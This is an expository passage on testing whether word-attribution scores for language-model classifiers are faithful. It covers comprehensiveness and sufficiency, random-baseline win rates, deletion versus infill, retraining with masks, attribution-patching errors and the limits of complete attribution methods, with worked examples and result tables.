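In an ordinary review without planted tokens, nobody knows in advance which words the classifier relies on. Researchers can still test an attribution by running the model again without the highest-scoring words, or with only those words. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should weaken in the first case and stay mostly the same in the second.

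### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER, a benchmark DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, made these two tests standard. *Comprehensiveness* is how much removing the top words lowers the probability of the predicted class. *Sufficiency* concerns how much of that probability remains with only the top words.

Suppose an attribution picks "gorgeous" and "witty" in the invented classifier from the first section. Removing both lowers the probability of positive from 99.97% to only 88%, because "seductive" is still there. Keeping both and removing "seductive" gives a probability of 99.3%. The two words are therefore almost sufficient, but their comprehensiveness is only 12 percentage points. Comprehensiveness can be low because other words in the review also signal a positive judgement, even when the attribution picked the right words.

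The main objection to both tests is that a text with words missing is unlike the model's training data. The model's output may change because the text is strange, in which case removing almost any words would change it. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) cites an argument by Zhao and Shan that predictions for such texts probably don't reflect the reasoning a model uses for whole sentences.

*ICE*, a preprint by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), shows that raw scores can mislead. In one experiment, they tested sentences from models' written reasoning, rather than words in a review, across 120 combinations of model, task and measure. They judged each combination by its raw score and by whether the chosen sentences did better than random ones. The two verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the Stanford Sentiment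 Treebank, comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but the chosen sentences beat random ones only 20% of the time.

### Comparing the top words with random words

Basu and Chakraborty therefore build the random comparison into their test for word scores. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and compute how much of the prediction survives:

share retained = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

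Here s is the model's score for its original answer, and "empty" is the prompt without the review. In the paper's worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive. The score is 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 when the whole review is removed. The share retained is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the top tokens beat 46 of the 50, the *win rate* is 92%. Scores that carry no information should give a win rate of about 50%. The general damage from deleting most of a text affects the random sets too, so it largely cancels out.

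Ties count as losses, which lowers the chance level in very short texts. If the text has five tokens and the test keeps one, a random draw picks the same token a fifth of the time, so random scores would win only about 40% of comparisons. In a text of 20 tokens there are 4,845 ways to choose four, so ties from random draws are rare and the effect is negligible.

The main experiment covered seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each dataset. The table gives the win rates in percent when the researchers kept the highlighted 20% of tokens and deleted the rest. The attention scores are averages over all heads and layers.

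| Model | Gradient, SST-2 | Gradient, IMDB | Attention, SST-2 | Attention, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.0 | 42.6 | 60.6 | 44.0 |
| LFM2 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 42.4 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 55.4 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 94.9 |
| Mistral | 47.4 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek | 40.5 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 84.6 |

On SST-2, gradient scores did worse than chance in five of the seven models and only slightly better than chance in the other two. On IMDB, they ranged from 42.6% to 91.4% depending on the model. Attention did better than gradient scores in 13 of the 14 comparisons, even though attention weights are in principle a poor guide to importance.

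With two other datasets, one on inference and one on news topics, the comparison covered 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. In 18 of them the top tokens did worse than random ones, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. But nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%. The confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other combinations extend about 2 to 5 points in each direction, so several of these results may be due to chance.

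The clearest failures are four SST-2 sentences tested on Llama 3.1. In the sentence containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient highlighted "a" and none of the three adjectives. It also highlighted "a" in two other sentences and "uses" in the fourth. The win rate was 0% in all four, since random tokens preserved the prediction better than the highlighted ones. That result is the evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, not the fact that "a" seems an odd choice. Attention sinks may have raised the gradients of these early words. However, the four sentences were chosen as illustrations, and Llama 3.1's average win rate on SST-2 was 46%.

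These results are hard to compare with those for planted tokens because the preprint doesn't give its method for turning gradients into scores. The method could matter a lot, since the gradient norm found planted tokens in BERT far more reliably than gradient times input did.

Some of the models were also poor classifiers. With five prompts, GPT-2 classified 52% to 74% of SST-2 sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The gradient's win rate varied from 46% to 65% across the same prompts. If a model hardly responds to a review's sentiment, there may be no decisive sentiment words to find.

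Basu and Chakraborty also ran their test on BERT, where gradients did better. On IMDB, the gradient's top tokens were significantly better than random ones in 57% of reviews, compared with 33% for attention and none for integrated gradients or LIME. On SST-2, only LIME had significant results, in 11% of sentences.

The scores of 0% are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covers all 500 reviews, at least 50 of them must reach that value before any counts as significant. A method that clearly beat random tokens in 40 reviews, or 8%, would then score 0%.

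### Deleting words or replacing them

Deletion makes a text much shorter as well as less grammatical, so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with *infill*, which replaces the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They excluded replacements that strongly suggest a label, since a word like "dreadful" would change the sentiment. With infill instead of deletion, the share retained in their worked example fell from 0.79 to 0.39, and the win rate fell from 92% to 68%.

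They present infill as closer to what the model saw in training. The length is closer, but the wording hardly is, since the example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". Infill therefore makes the input strange in a different way, which is still useful for checking whether a result depends on the kind of strangeness.

Win rates often differ depending on whether words are deleted or replaced with infill. The largest gap was for attention scores in Llama 3.2 on the inference dataset, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For gradient scores on the same model and dataset, the win rate hardly changed, at 83.7% and 83.4%. For attention on SST-2, infill lowered the win rate by 8 to 9 points for three models and changed it by less than 2 points for the other four. On IMDB, infill usually gave higher win rates, and Llama 3.2's rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. The researchers suggest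 that deleting most of a long review damages it especially badly.

Masking words changed the results even more. In a small test with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences, the gradient's win rate was 53% when the unselected words were deleted but 22% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. GPT-2 did not learn to treat such a token as a gap. Ties counted as losses, so the win rate may have been so far below 50% because many of the masked texts led to the same output whichever words remained.

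Basu and Chakraborty recommend removing words in at least two ways and treating the explanation as uncertain if the results disagree. Agreement between two methods is more convincing, but both could share a bias because neither produces normal reviews.

### Keeping the same amount of text

A cutoff such as 20% ignores most of the information in the scores. Zhao and Shan instead keep or blank out each token at random, using its score as the probability of keeping it, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays in 90% of the trials.

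Huang and Chan found that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. For Llama on IMDB, random scores got a better sufficiency result than plain gradients, but they kept 80 words on average, while plain gradients kept only 21.

Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 29% of the tokens on average. Raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps 45% and leaves the ranking unchanged. The researchers repeat the test with shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

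They measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move from those for the full text. If D is this distance, then

keeping score = (D(all blank) − D(kept words)) / D(all blank)

removal score = D(after removal) / D(all blank)

Each cell in the table gives the keeping score, then the removal score. Higher is better for both, and the keeping score can't fall below zero. The models are Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion.

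| Method | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, IMDB | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.549 / 0.318 | 0.557 / 0.422 | 0.337 / 0.560 | 0.293 / 0.618 |
| Plain gradient | 0.503 / 0.253 | 0.420 / 0.296 | 0.413 / 0.347 | 0.402 / 0.388 |
| Gradient times input | 0.493 / 0.258 | 0.384 / 0.273 | 0.297 / 0.277 | 0.431 / 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.526 / 0.276 | 0.412 / 0.293 | 0.357 / 0.366 | 0.362 / 0.357 |
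| Grad-ELLM | 0.563 / 0.304 | 0.572 / 0.430 | 0.396 / 0.464 | 0.400 / 0.530 |

Random scores beat all three standard gradient methods in every removal test and in every keeping test on Llama. In the keeping tests on Mistral, the gradient methods usually beat random scores. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, combines gradients with attention. It did better than the standard methods in most comparisons but still often lost to random scores. Its results may also make it look slightly better than it is, because, according to an appendix, the researchers used the same measures to choose how many layers it uses for each model and dataset.

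These measures depend on how well the scores work as probabilities, as well as on whether they put the words in the right order. Huang and Chan also ran simpler tests that use only the order. When they added words back from the highest score down, all three gradient methods restored the original label sooner than a random order did, for both models and both datasets. With Llama on SST-2, the average chance of a wrong label as words were added back was 26% for a random order and 20 to 22% for the gradient methods. When they removed words in the same order, the gradient methods did not consistently beat a random order.

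Redundancy would explain this difference, since removing a few high-scoring words leaves others that support the answer. The result for adding words back also complicates Basu and Chakraborty's finding that gradients did worse than chance for Mistral on SST-2. They tested one cutoff, and the two studies may have computed the gradient scores differently.

Another experiment suggests that the strangeness of the altered texts affects the results. Huang and Chan saved the attention weights from the full text and reused them for the altered one, so that blanking out a word could not change them. All three gradient methods then beat random scores in the keeping test on both models and both datasets. For Llama on IMDB, they scored 0.62 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for random scores. Results in the removal test were still mixed.

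The poor results without saved attention weights may thus come partly from shifts in attention when words are missing from a text. But words also influence attention in normal reviews, and fixing the weights excludes that influence from the test. Fixing them also favours methods that mostly ignore shifts in attention.

The results were somewhat different for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Integrated gradients beat random scores in both tests on SST-2 and IMDB, though only narrowly in the removal tests. Plain gradients and gradient times input beat random scores only in the keeping test on SST-2.

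### A third test on long reviews

Other evidence also suggests that plain gradients are weak on IMDB in Llama 3.1. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) replaced the embeddings of top-scoring review tokens with zeros and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also tested keeping the top tokens and setting the other review tokens to zero. The figures are areas under the curve for the probability of the correct answer as the number of top tokens varies, which is roughly how much of the probability remains on average.

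| Method | Top tokens removed (lower is better) | Top tokens kept (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients and gradient times input did about as well as random choice. Integrated gradients did much better when the test kept the top tokens, but only a little better when it removed them. The researchers' own method did best. It starts from the direction that raises the answer's logit and carries that direction back through a simplified, linear version of the network, using one forward and one backward pass. This resembles the relevance propagation methods described earlier. The method's success suggests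 that a backward pass can give useful word scores even where the raw gradient doesn't.

Even random removal left the probability high, partly because long reviews are redundant. Unlike Basu and Chakraborty's formula, the measure also doesn't subtract the probability that the model would give the answer without a review. If the model chooses between two labels, that probability may be around one half, which leaves little room for any method to lower the score.

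Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may produce unfamiliar inputs. As a check, they compared their scores for 1,024 attention heads with the results of activation patching, which uses values from a real text instead of zeros, and found a correlation of 0.80. This supports their method for attention heads on a different task, but not for words in a review.

### Retraining after each removal

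In a procedure called ROAR, researchers mask the top-scoring tokens throughout the dataset, train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy. If the tokens were important, accuracy should fall further than it does after random masking. Because the new model saw many masks during training, their unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

Redundant words can make a good attribution look bad in this test too. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" correctly gets a high score and is masked, the retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, and accuracy stays high. Their recursive version computes new scores with the retrained model before each further round of masking, so a good method should pick "liked" next.

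They summarise the results by measuring how far accuracy falls below the curve for random masking, as a share of the largest possible fall. Suppose random masking leaves accuracy at 80%, masking the top tokens leaves it at 70%, and masking everything leaves it at 40%. The score at that masking level is (80 − 70) / (80 − 40), or 25%. The full measure uses the areas between the curves over all masking levels. The table gives the results in percent for RoBERTa and an LSTM.

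| Method | RoBERTa, SST | RoBERTa, IMDB | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 26.1 | 25.4 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Gradient times input | 18.6 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9 | 35.1 | 37.8 | 32.5 |

All three methods did clearly better than random masking for RoBERTa. The gradient norm did better than gradient times input in the transformer and worse in the LSTM, as in the experiments with planted tokens. Two quite different tests therefore support the conclusion that which of the two is better depends on the network. Their results differ for integrated gradients, which did best here but often missed planted tokens in BERT.

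A serious drawback of retraining is that the test no longer examines the original model. Each new model can learn to rely on different words, so the results show how well an attribution method works for a type of model and a dataset, but don't show whether its scores for a particular classifier are right.

Masking can also leak the label. If researchers mask "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, based on the scores, a new model trained on the masked reviews can learn that a visible "bad" means positive. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make an attribution look worse than it is, but not better.

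The procedure also takes a lot of compute. With masking in steps of 10% and five random seeds, evaluating each attribution method takes about 45 training runs per dataset. That is feasible for RoBERTa but much less so for a large decoder.

### Training the model on masked text

A model that learns to handle masked words during its normal training doesn't need retraining for every test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says a 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues used this approach during fine-tuning, and applies it from the start of pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked, so a review with a few masked words is a familiar kind of input.

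The paper also defines faithfulness in relation to a stated family of interventions, such as masking words. The scores must meet two conditions:

1. *Agreement*: the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within a chosen tolerance.
2. *Validity*: the training covered inputs altered in this way.

Suppose "gorgeous" has a gradient-times-input score of 0.50, which predicts that masking the word will lower the positive logit by 0.50. If masking lowers it by 0.45 and the tolerance is 0.10, the prediction is within tolerance. But replacing "gorgeous" with "dreadful" might lower the logit by 3, far more than the score predicts. An attribution can therefore be faithful for one intervention and unfaithful for another, which is consistent with the large gaps between deletion and infill.

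Under this definition, deleting words from a review fails the validity condition for an ordinary decoder, even if the scores predict the result well. Gradients can fail the agreement condition even in a model trained on masks, because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change and masking a word is a large one.

Even if a model was trained with masks, masking one word may barely change its answer when other words carry the same sentiment. If "gorgeous" is masked in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a model trained to fill gaps can infer from the other adjectives that the missing word is probably favourable. Training also masks words at random, while a test of comprehensiveness masks the strongest ones together. The training data therefore includes far fewer texts in which every word of praise is masked and everything else is present than texts with random gaps.

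The method's main drawback is that it requires control over training, so it can't validate scores for a model that someone else has already trained without masks. One could fine-tune such a model on altered texts, as the F-Fidelity method does, but Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a changed model and not the one in use.

It is less clear how much performance a model loses when it is trained with masks. Steerling-8B's developers report that on benchmarks it scores on average within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These figures are the developers' own. Steerling-8B also has an added layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training with masks.

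## Does a high score mean that the word caused the decision?

If two reviews differ in only one word and a model gives them different outputs, that word caused the difference, because nothing else changed. This makes causal claims easier to test for a classifier than for a medicine, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. But the result depends on how the second review is written, which a word score doesn't specify.

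### What a causal claim has to specify

The claim that "good" caused a negative verdict is incomplete until one says what could have stood in its place. For a replacement w′, the effect is

effect = f(text with w′ in place of the word) − f(text)

A complete claim that a word caused the decision includes the word, its replacement, the output f and whatever stays fixed, which is normally the other words. Huang and Chan's experiment also held the attention weights fixed at their saved values, so it measured a narrower effect. Deleting a word changes more than that word, because it moves every later word one position to the left.

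For "The film was not good", three simple changes answer different questions:

| Change | New text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was not" | Whether the verdict needs any word in this place |
| Neutral substitute | "The film was not French" | Whether the verdict needs a word that expresses an opinion |
| Antonym | "The film was not bad" | Whether reversing the word's sentiment reverses the verdict |

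The answers to these three questions could differ for the same model. None of the answers follows directly from the usual scores, because those scores compare the word's embedding with a zero vector, another chosen baseline or a vector very close to the embedding itself.

### "Not good" in numbers

Let x be the sentiment of the adjective, with 1 for "good", 0 for a neutral or missing word and −1 for "bad". Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it isn't. A simple model of negation is

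f(x, n) = x(1 − 2n)

"Good" alone gives 1 and "not good" gives −1. For "not good", the derivatives with respect to x and n are 1 − 2n = −1 and −2x = −2. Both inputs equal 1, so these are also the gradient-times-input scores. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so the derivatives are 1 − 2α and −2α, which average 0 and −1 over the path.

| | "good" | "not" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
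| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 (sum) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 (sum) |
| Actual change when deleted | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Deleting "good" moves the output from −1 to 0, so the negative verdict depends on that word. Yet integrated gradients gives "good" a score of zero, the same as a word that has no effect on the output.

Writing the function as x − 2xn shows why. "Good" alone contributes +1, and the combination of "good" and "not" contributes −2. Integrated gradients divides the −2 equally between the two words, which leaves "good" with 1 − 1 = 0. Gradient times input assigns the full −2 to each word. The resulting scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either word alone, but they count the combination twice, so they add up to −3 although the two words together changed the output by only −1.

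Both methods calculate correctly, but two numbers can't represent the model's three separate effects (+1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −2 for the pair).

Changing the baseline changes the scores again. If the baseline is "not bad", where f is +1, integrated gradients gives −2 to "good" and 0 to "not". This is a reasonable explanation of why the model rates "not good" lower than "not bad", since "not" appears in both, but it would poorly explain why the model rates "not good" lower than "good".

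### Attribution patching

Researchers use the same first-order estimate inside the network. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests, which is 144 runs for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and far more for the neurons of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass. If a is an activation, δ is the change that the patch would make and M is the output score, then

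actual effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching applies the formula for swapping a word's embedding to a vector in the middle of the network, and it too can be inaccurate when the change is large. *AtP* (2024), by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, identified two ways in which the method can miss important components.

The linear estimate can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and one position's score exceeds the other's by 7. Softmax gives the higher-scoring position 99.9% of the weight. A patch that reverses the gap to −7 would move almost all the weight to the other position. But the slope of the softmax is so small at the starting point that the linear estimate predicts a shift of only 1.3 percentage points. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched values and use gradients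 only for the rest of the network.

The other is cancellation, where a component raises the output by one route and lowers it by another, so that the two gradients nearly cancel. A small error in either estimate can then hide a real effect. The study's remedy is to drop parts of the backward pass at random, so that the two routes don't always cancel. It also suggests patching random groups of the low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effects could be.

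Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. One might expect a neuron's own activation function to be responsible, but the curvature of the network as a whole was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). They therefore compute the next term of the Taylor approximation for the whole network, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. The size of this term relative to the first-order estimate serves as a warning:

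reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

In the earlier example of 3x − x², the slope predicted a change of 2 and the curvature term was −4, so the reliability score is 2. A score near or above 1 means that the omitted curvature term could change the estimate's size or even its sign, as it did in that example.

On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used a threshold of 0.3 to look for estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components had bad estimates. By these figures, about one estimate in six was wrong by more than 50%.

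The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must continue a sentence with the right one of two people's names. The last column gives the error with the correction applied in five small steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature term | In five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
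| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction nearly removes the error in two of these cases but hardly helps on factual questions. A single step made Pythia's estimates worse. An error can also affect which components researchers notice. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The curvature term moved it up to 12th.

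The relevance-based gradient may also be an improvement. Jafari and colleagues found that it estimates patching effects better than the raw gradient does. Zhang and Wang also say it produces more faithful circuits, though they left it out of their own comparison because it works at a different level of detail. Modified gradients don't help by every measure. GIM, a method that changes the backward pass partly to deal with softmax, was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang tested single components. However, GIM's developers designed it for a different goal, finding connections between components.

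Even accurate estimates for single components don't add up to their combined effect when the components interact. Ernst and colleagues changed pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 and found that the best strength could differ between the two neurons in a pair. Scores for single words also don't add up when the words interact, as "not" and "good" do.

### Do scores match measured effects?

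Different attribution methods often highlight the same things. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether this agreement confirms the methods, using SST-2 and features inside GPT-2 small. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a small neural probe to predict sentiment from 116 of these features, and scored each feature's influence on the probe with gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP averages the effect of switching on an input over the different orders in which the inputs could be switched on.

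To measure the features' effects, they strengthened each one at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table gives rank correlations between the sizes of the scores, and between the scores and the sizes of the effects.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 0.62 |
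| Gradient times input and SHAP | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients and measured effect | 0.28 |
| SHAP and measured effect | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input and measured effect | 0.20 |

The methods agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the measured effects, and the last correlation in the table wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 toward "wonderful" or "awful". The agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because all three explain the same probe relative to the same background sentences, and two of them use its gradients.

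However, the experiment is a harsh test of the scores, because they explain the probe while the effects are measured in GPT-2's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, since they wanted to learn about the language model. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would still fail if GPT-2 used the features differently, and the probe classified only 73.5% of sentences correctly.

The poor results for direction may also come from averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed score over many sentences. With a linear probe, which they also tested, all three methods then give

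weight × (average activation in test sentences − average activation in background sentences)

Both sets of sentences were random samples from SST-2, and the background set had only 100 sentences. The difference in brackets is therefore mostly chance, and so is the sign of the score. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual sentences also avoid the averaging, but did only a little better. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP's correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

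In another part of the study, the researchers made edits with a known effect. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, producing 100 pairs across the two kinds of edit. They checked whether the linear probe's attributions picked out the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for added words but only 0.52 for deleted ones. The researchers suggest that deletions scored lower because they change many features slightly. Scores computed on a text also can't easily identify something the text no longer contains.

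Two other studies suggest that how well gradients match causal importance varies with the task and with which inputs are counted. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared the gradients of transformer components with their causal importance. The correlation was 0.72 in models that reversed sequences and 0.27 in models that sorted them. For sorting, it was about zero in one training run and −0.18 in another, where components with larger gradients tended to matter less.

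*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of changing tokens in Gemma 4 and a DeepSeek model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper's tentative explanation is that noise dominates the many tokens with scores near zero. If so, the scores could still be useful for finding the top few words but much less useful for ranking the rest.

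#### Where gradients do find causes

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained small transformers to predict the next values of time series they had simulated, so they knew which earlier values, about three on average, each variable depended on. They scored each input with a gradient-based form of relevance propagation, and also changed the input by one standard deviation to measure its effect on the prediction. The scores correlated strongly with the measured effects, and more strongly when the dependencies were linear. The scores also recovered the true dependencies at least as well as specialised methods for finding causes in time series.

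The paper supports this with a theorem. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, an input is a direct cause of the predicted value exactly when

average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)² > 0

where f is the ideal prediction and the average is over the whole dataset. The theorem assumes that the input window contains all the relevant past values, that causes act only after a delay, that no hidden factor creates false connections, and that effects don't cancel exactly.

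This average shows whether an input matters anywhere in the data, which is easier to determine than how much a word mattered in one review. For the negation model, the squared derivative with respect to x is (1 − 2n)², which is 1 whether or not "not" is present. So "good" can't get a score of zero, as it did with integrated gradients. Averaging also helps with saturation, because two words of praise that reduce each other's gradients to zero in one review can still have non-zero gradients in others.

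The theorem also assumes inputs that vary continuously over a range, as a temperature or a price can. But a language model is never trained on most of the vectors between word embeddings, so its gradients there may be meaningless.

Wang, Wang and Huang wanted to use a transformer to discover what causes what in the system that produced the data. In sentiment analysis, the question is what caused the model's output. If a classifier relies on an actor's name, the name influenced its output even though it didn't make the reviewer dislike the film. Wang, Wang and Huang's models also found more false connections when the data contained hidden variables, and reviews contain many words that occur together for reasons nobody recorded.

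### Learning the scores by intervening

Instead of estimating the effect of interventions, one can train the scores to predict which interventions preserve the answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this for components such as attention heads and neurons. Their method starts with pairs of texts that have different answers and gives every component a score of zero. Each training step then does the following:

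1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a mask between 0 and 1 for each component, with a total of k.
3. Run the model on the first text, mixing in each component's value from the second text to the extent that its mask is below 1.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model comes closer to its answer for the first text.

Each component's mask is σ(s + c), where s is the component's score, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the masks add up to k. With scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and k = 2, c is zero and the masks are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Because k keeps changing, the same scores have to work for both small and large groups, and each group is contained in the next larger one.

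The method is closely related to gradient attribution. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step uses a version of gradient times input, and that after one step the scores are, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores can reflect the measured effects of replacing several components at once, including interactions between them.

It ranked first on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. These scores exaggerate the difference because the benchmark measures how much of the gap between two logits remains, which can exceed 100%. Very large values for some groups can therefore compensate for poor results elsewhere. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves and propose a second measure based on whether the model still prefers the right answer.

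The benchmark has no sentiment classification task, and the method learns one ranking for a whole task. To explain a single review, we would instead have to treat its words as the components and choose replacements for them. The scores would also mainly show which words are enough to preserve the verdict. If either "gorgeous" or "witty" could preserve it alone, training could rank one first and the other much lower.

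### What complete scores can't reveal

According to Arora and colleagues' summary, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changes near the actual input. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change from the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP both have these properties.

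A word represented by a single number is enough to show the difficulty. Let the word have x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, and compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 2x(1 − x)

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the word, so by completeness the word's score is 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −1, so making the word slightly stronger raises f and lowers g. Someone who sees only the score has to guess the same direction of change for both models, and will be right about exactly one of them.

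The same problem arises in longer texts. Adding the term 2x(1 − x) for one word to a model with any number of words leaves every integrated gradients score unchanged, but lowers the slope for that word by 2 at x = 1. By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the scores for the added term, which are all zero. The other words score zero because the term doesn't depend on them. By completeness, the word itself also scores zero, because the term is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1.

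The argument applies only to a class of models flexible enough to include such terms. Neural networks qualify, but linear models don't, and a linear model's slopes can be worked out from the scores. The argument also assumes that the person knows nothing else about the model. It therefore limits what the scores can guarantee, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative for the networks that training usually produces. Integrated gradients did find planted words and outperform random masking in some of the tests described earlier.

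Another possible objection is that the task doesn't suit these methods. Integrated gradients explains the whole change from the baseline to the input, so it unsurprisingly can't recover the slope at the input. The plain gradient gives that slope directly, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. However, it can't guarantee anything about the effect of replacing the word altogether.

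Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, for two reasons. Only the order of its scores matters, so the scores don't have to add up to a particular total. More importantly, in their view, the method follows Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to define the task and optimise for it directly. But the learned scores are optimised only for preserving an answer while components are replaced. There is no guarantee that they are right for a different question, such as what would happen if "good" became "bad".

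### How people read the highlights

People can misread even a correct score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed crowdworkers English and German texts with words shaded by importance, and asked how important the words had been to the model. The shading showed the answer, but unrelated properties such as word length still influenced the responses.

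The researchers tried adjusting the shading to compensate for words that people tended to overrate or underrate and, separately, replacing the shading with bar charts. Both methods reduced some of the distortion, but neither can supply information that the score lacks. If integrated gradients gives "good" a score of zero in "not good", even a reader who interprets the chart perfectly cannot tell from it that the negative verdict depends on "good".
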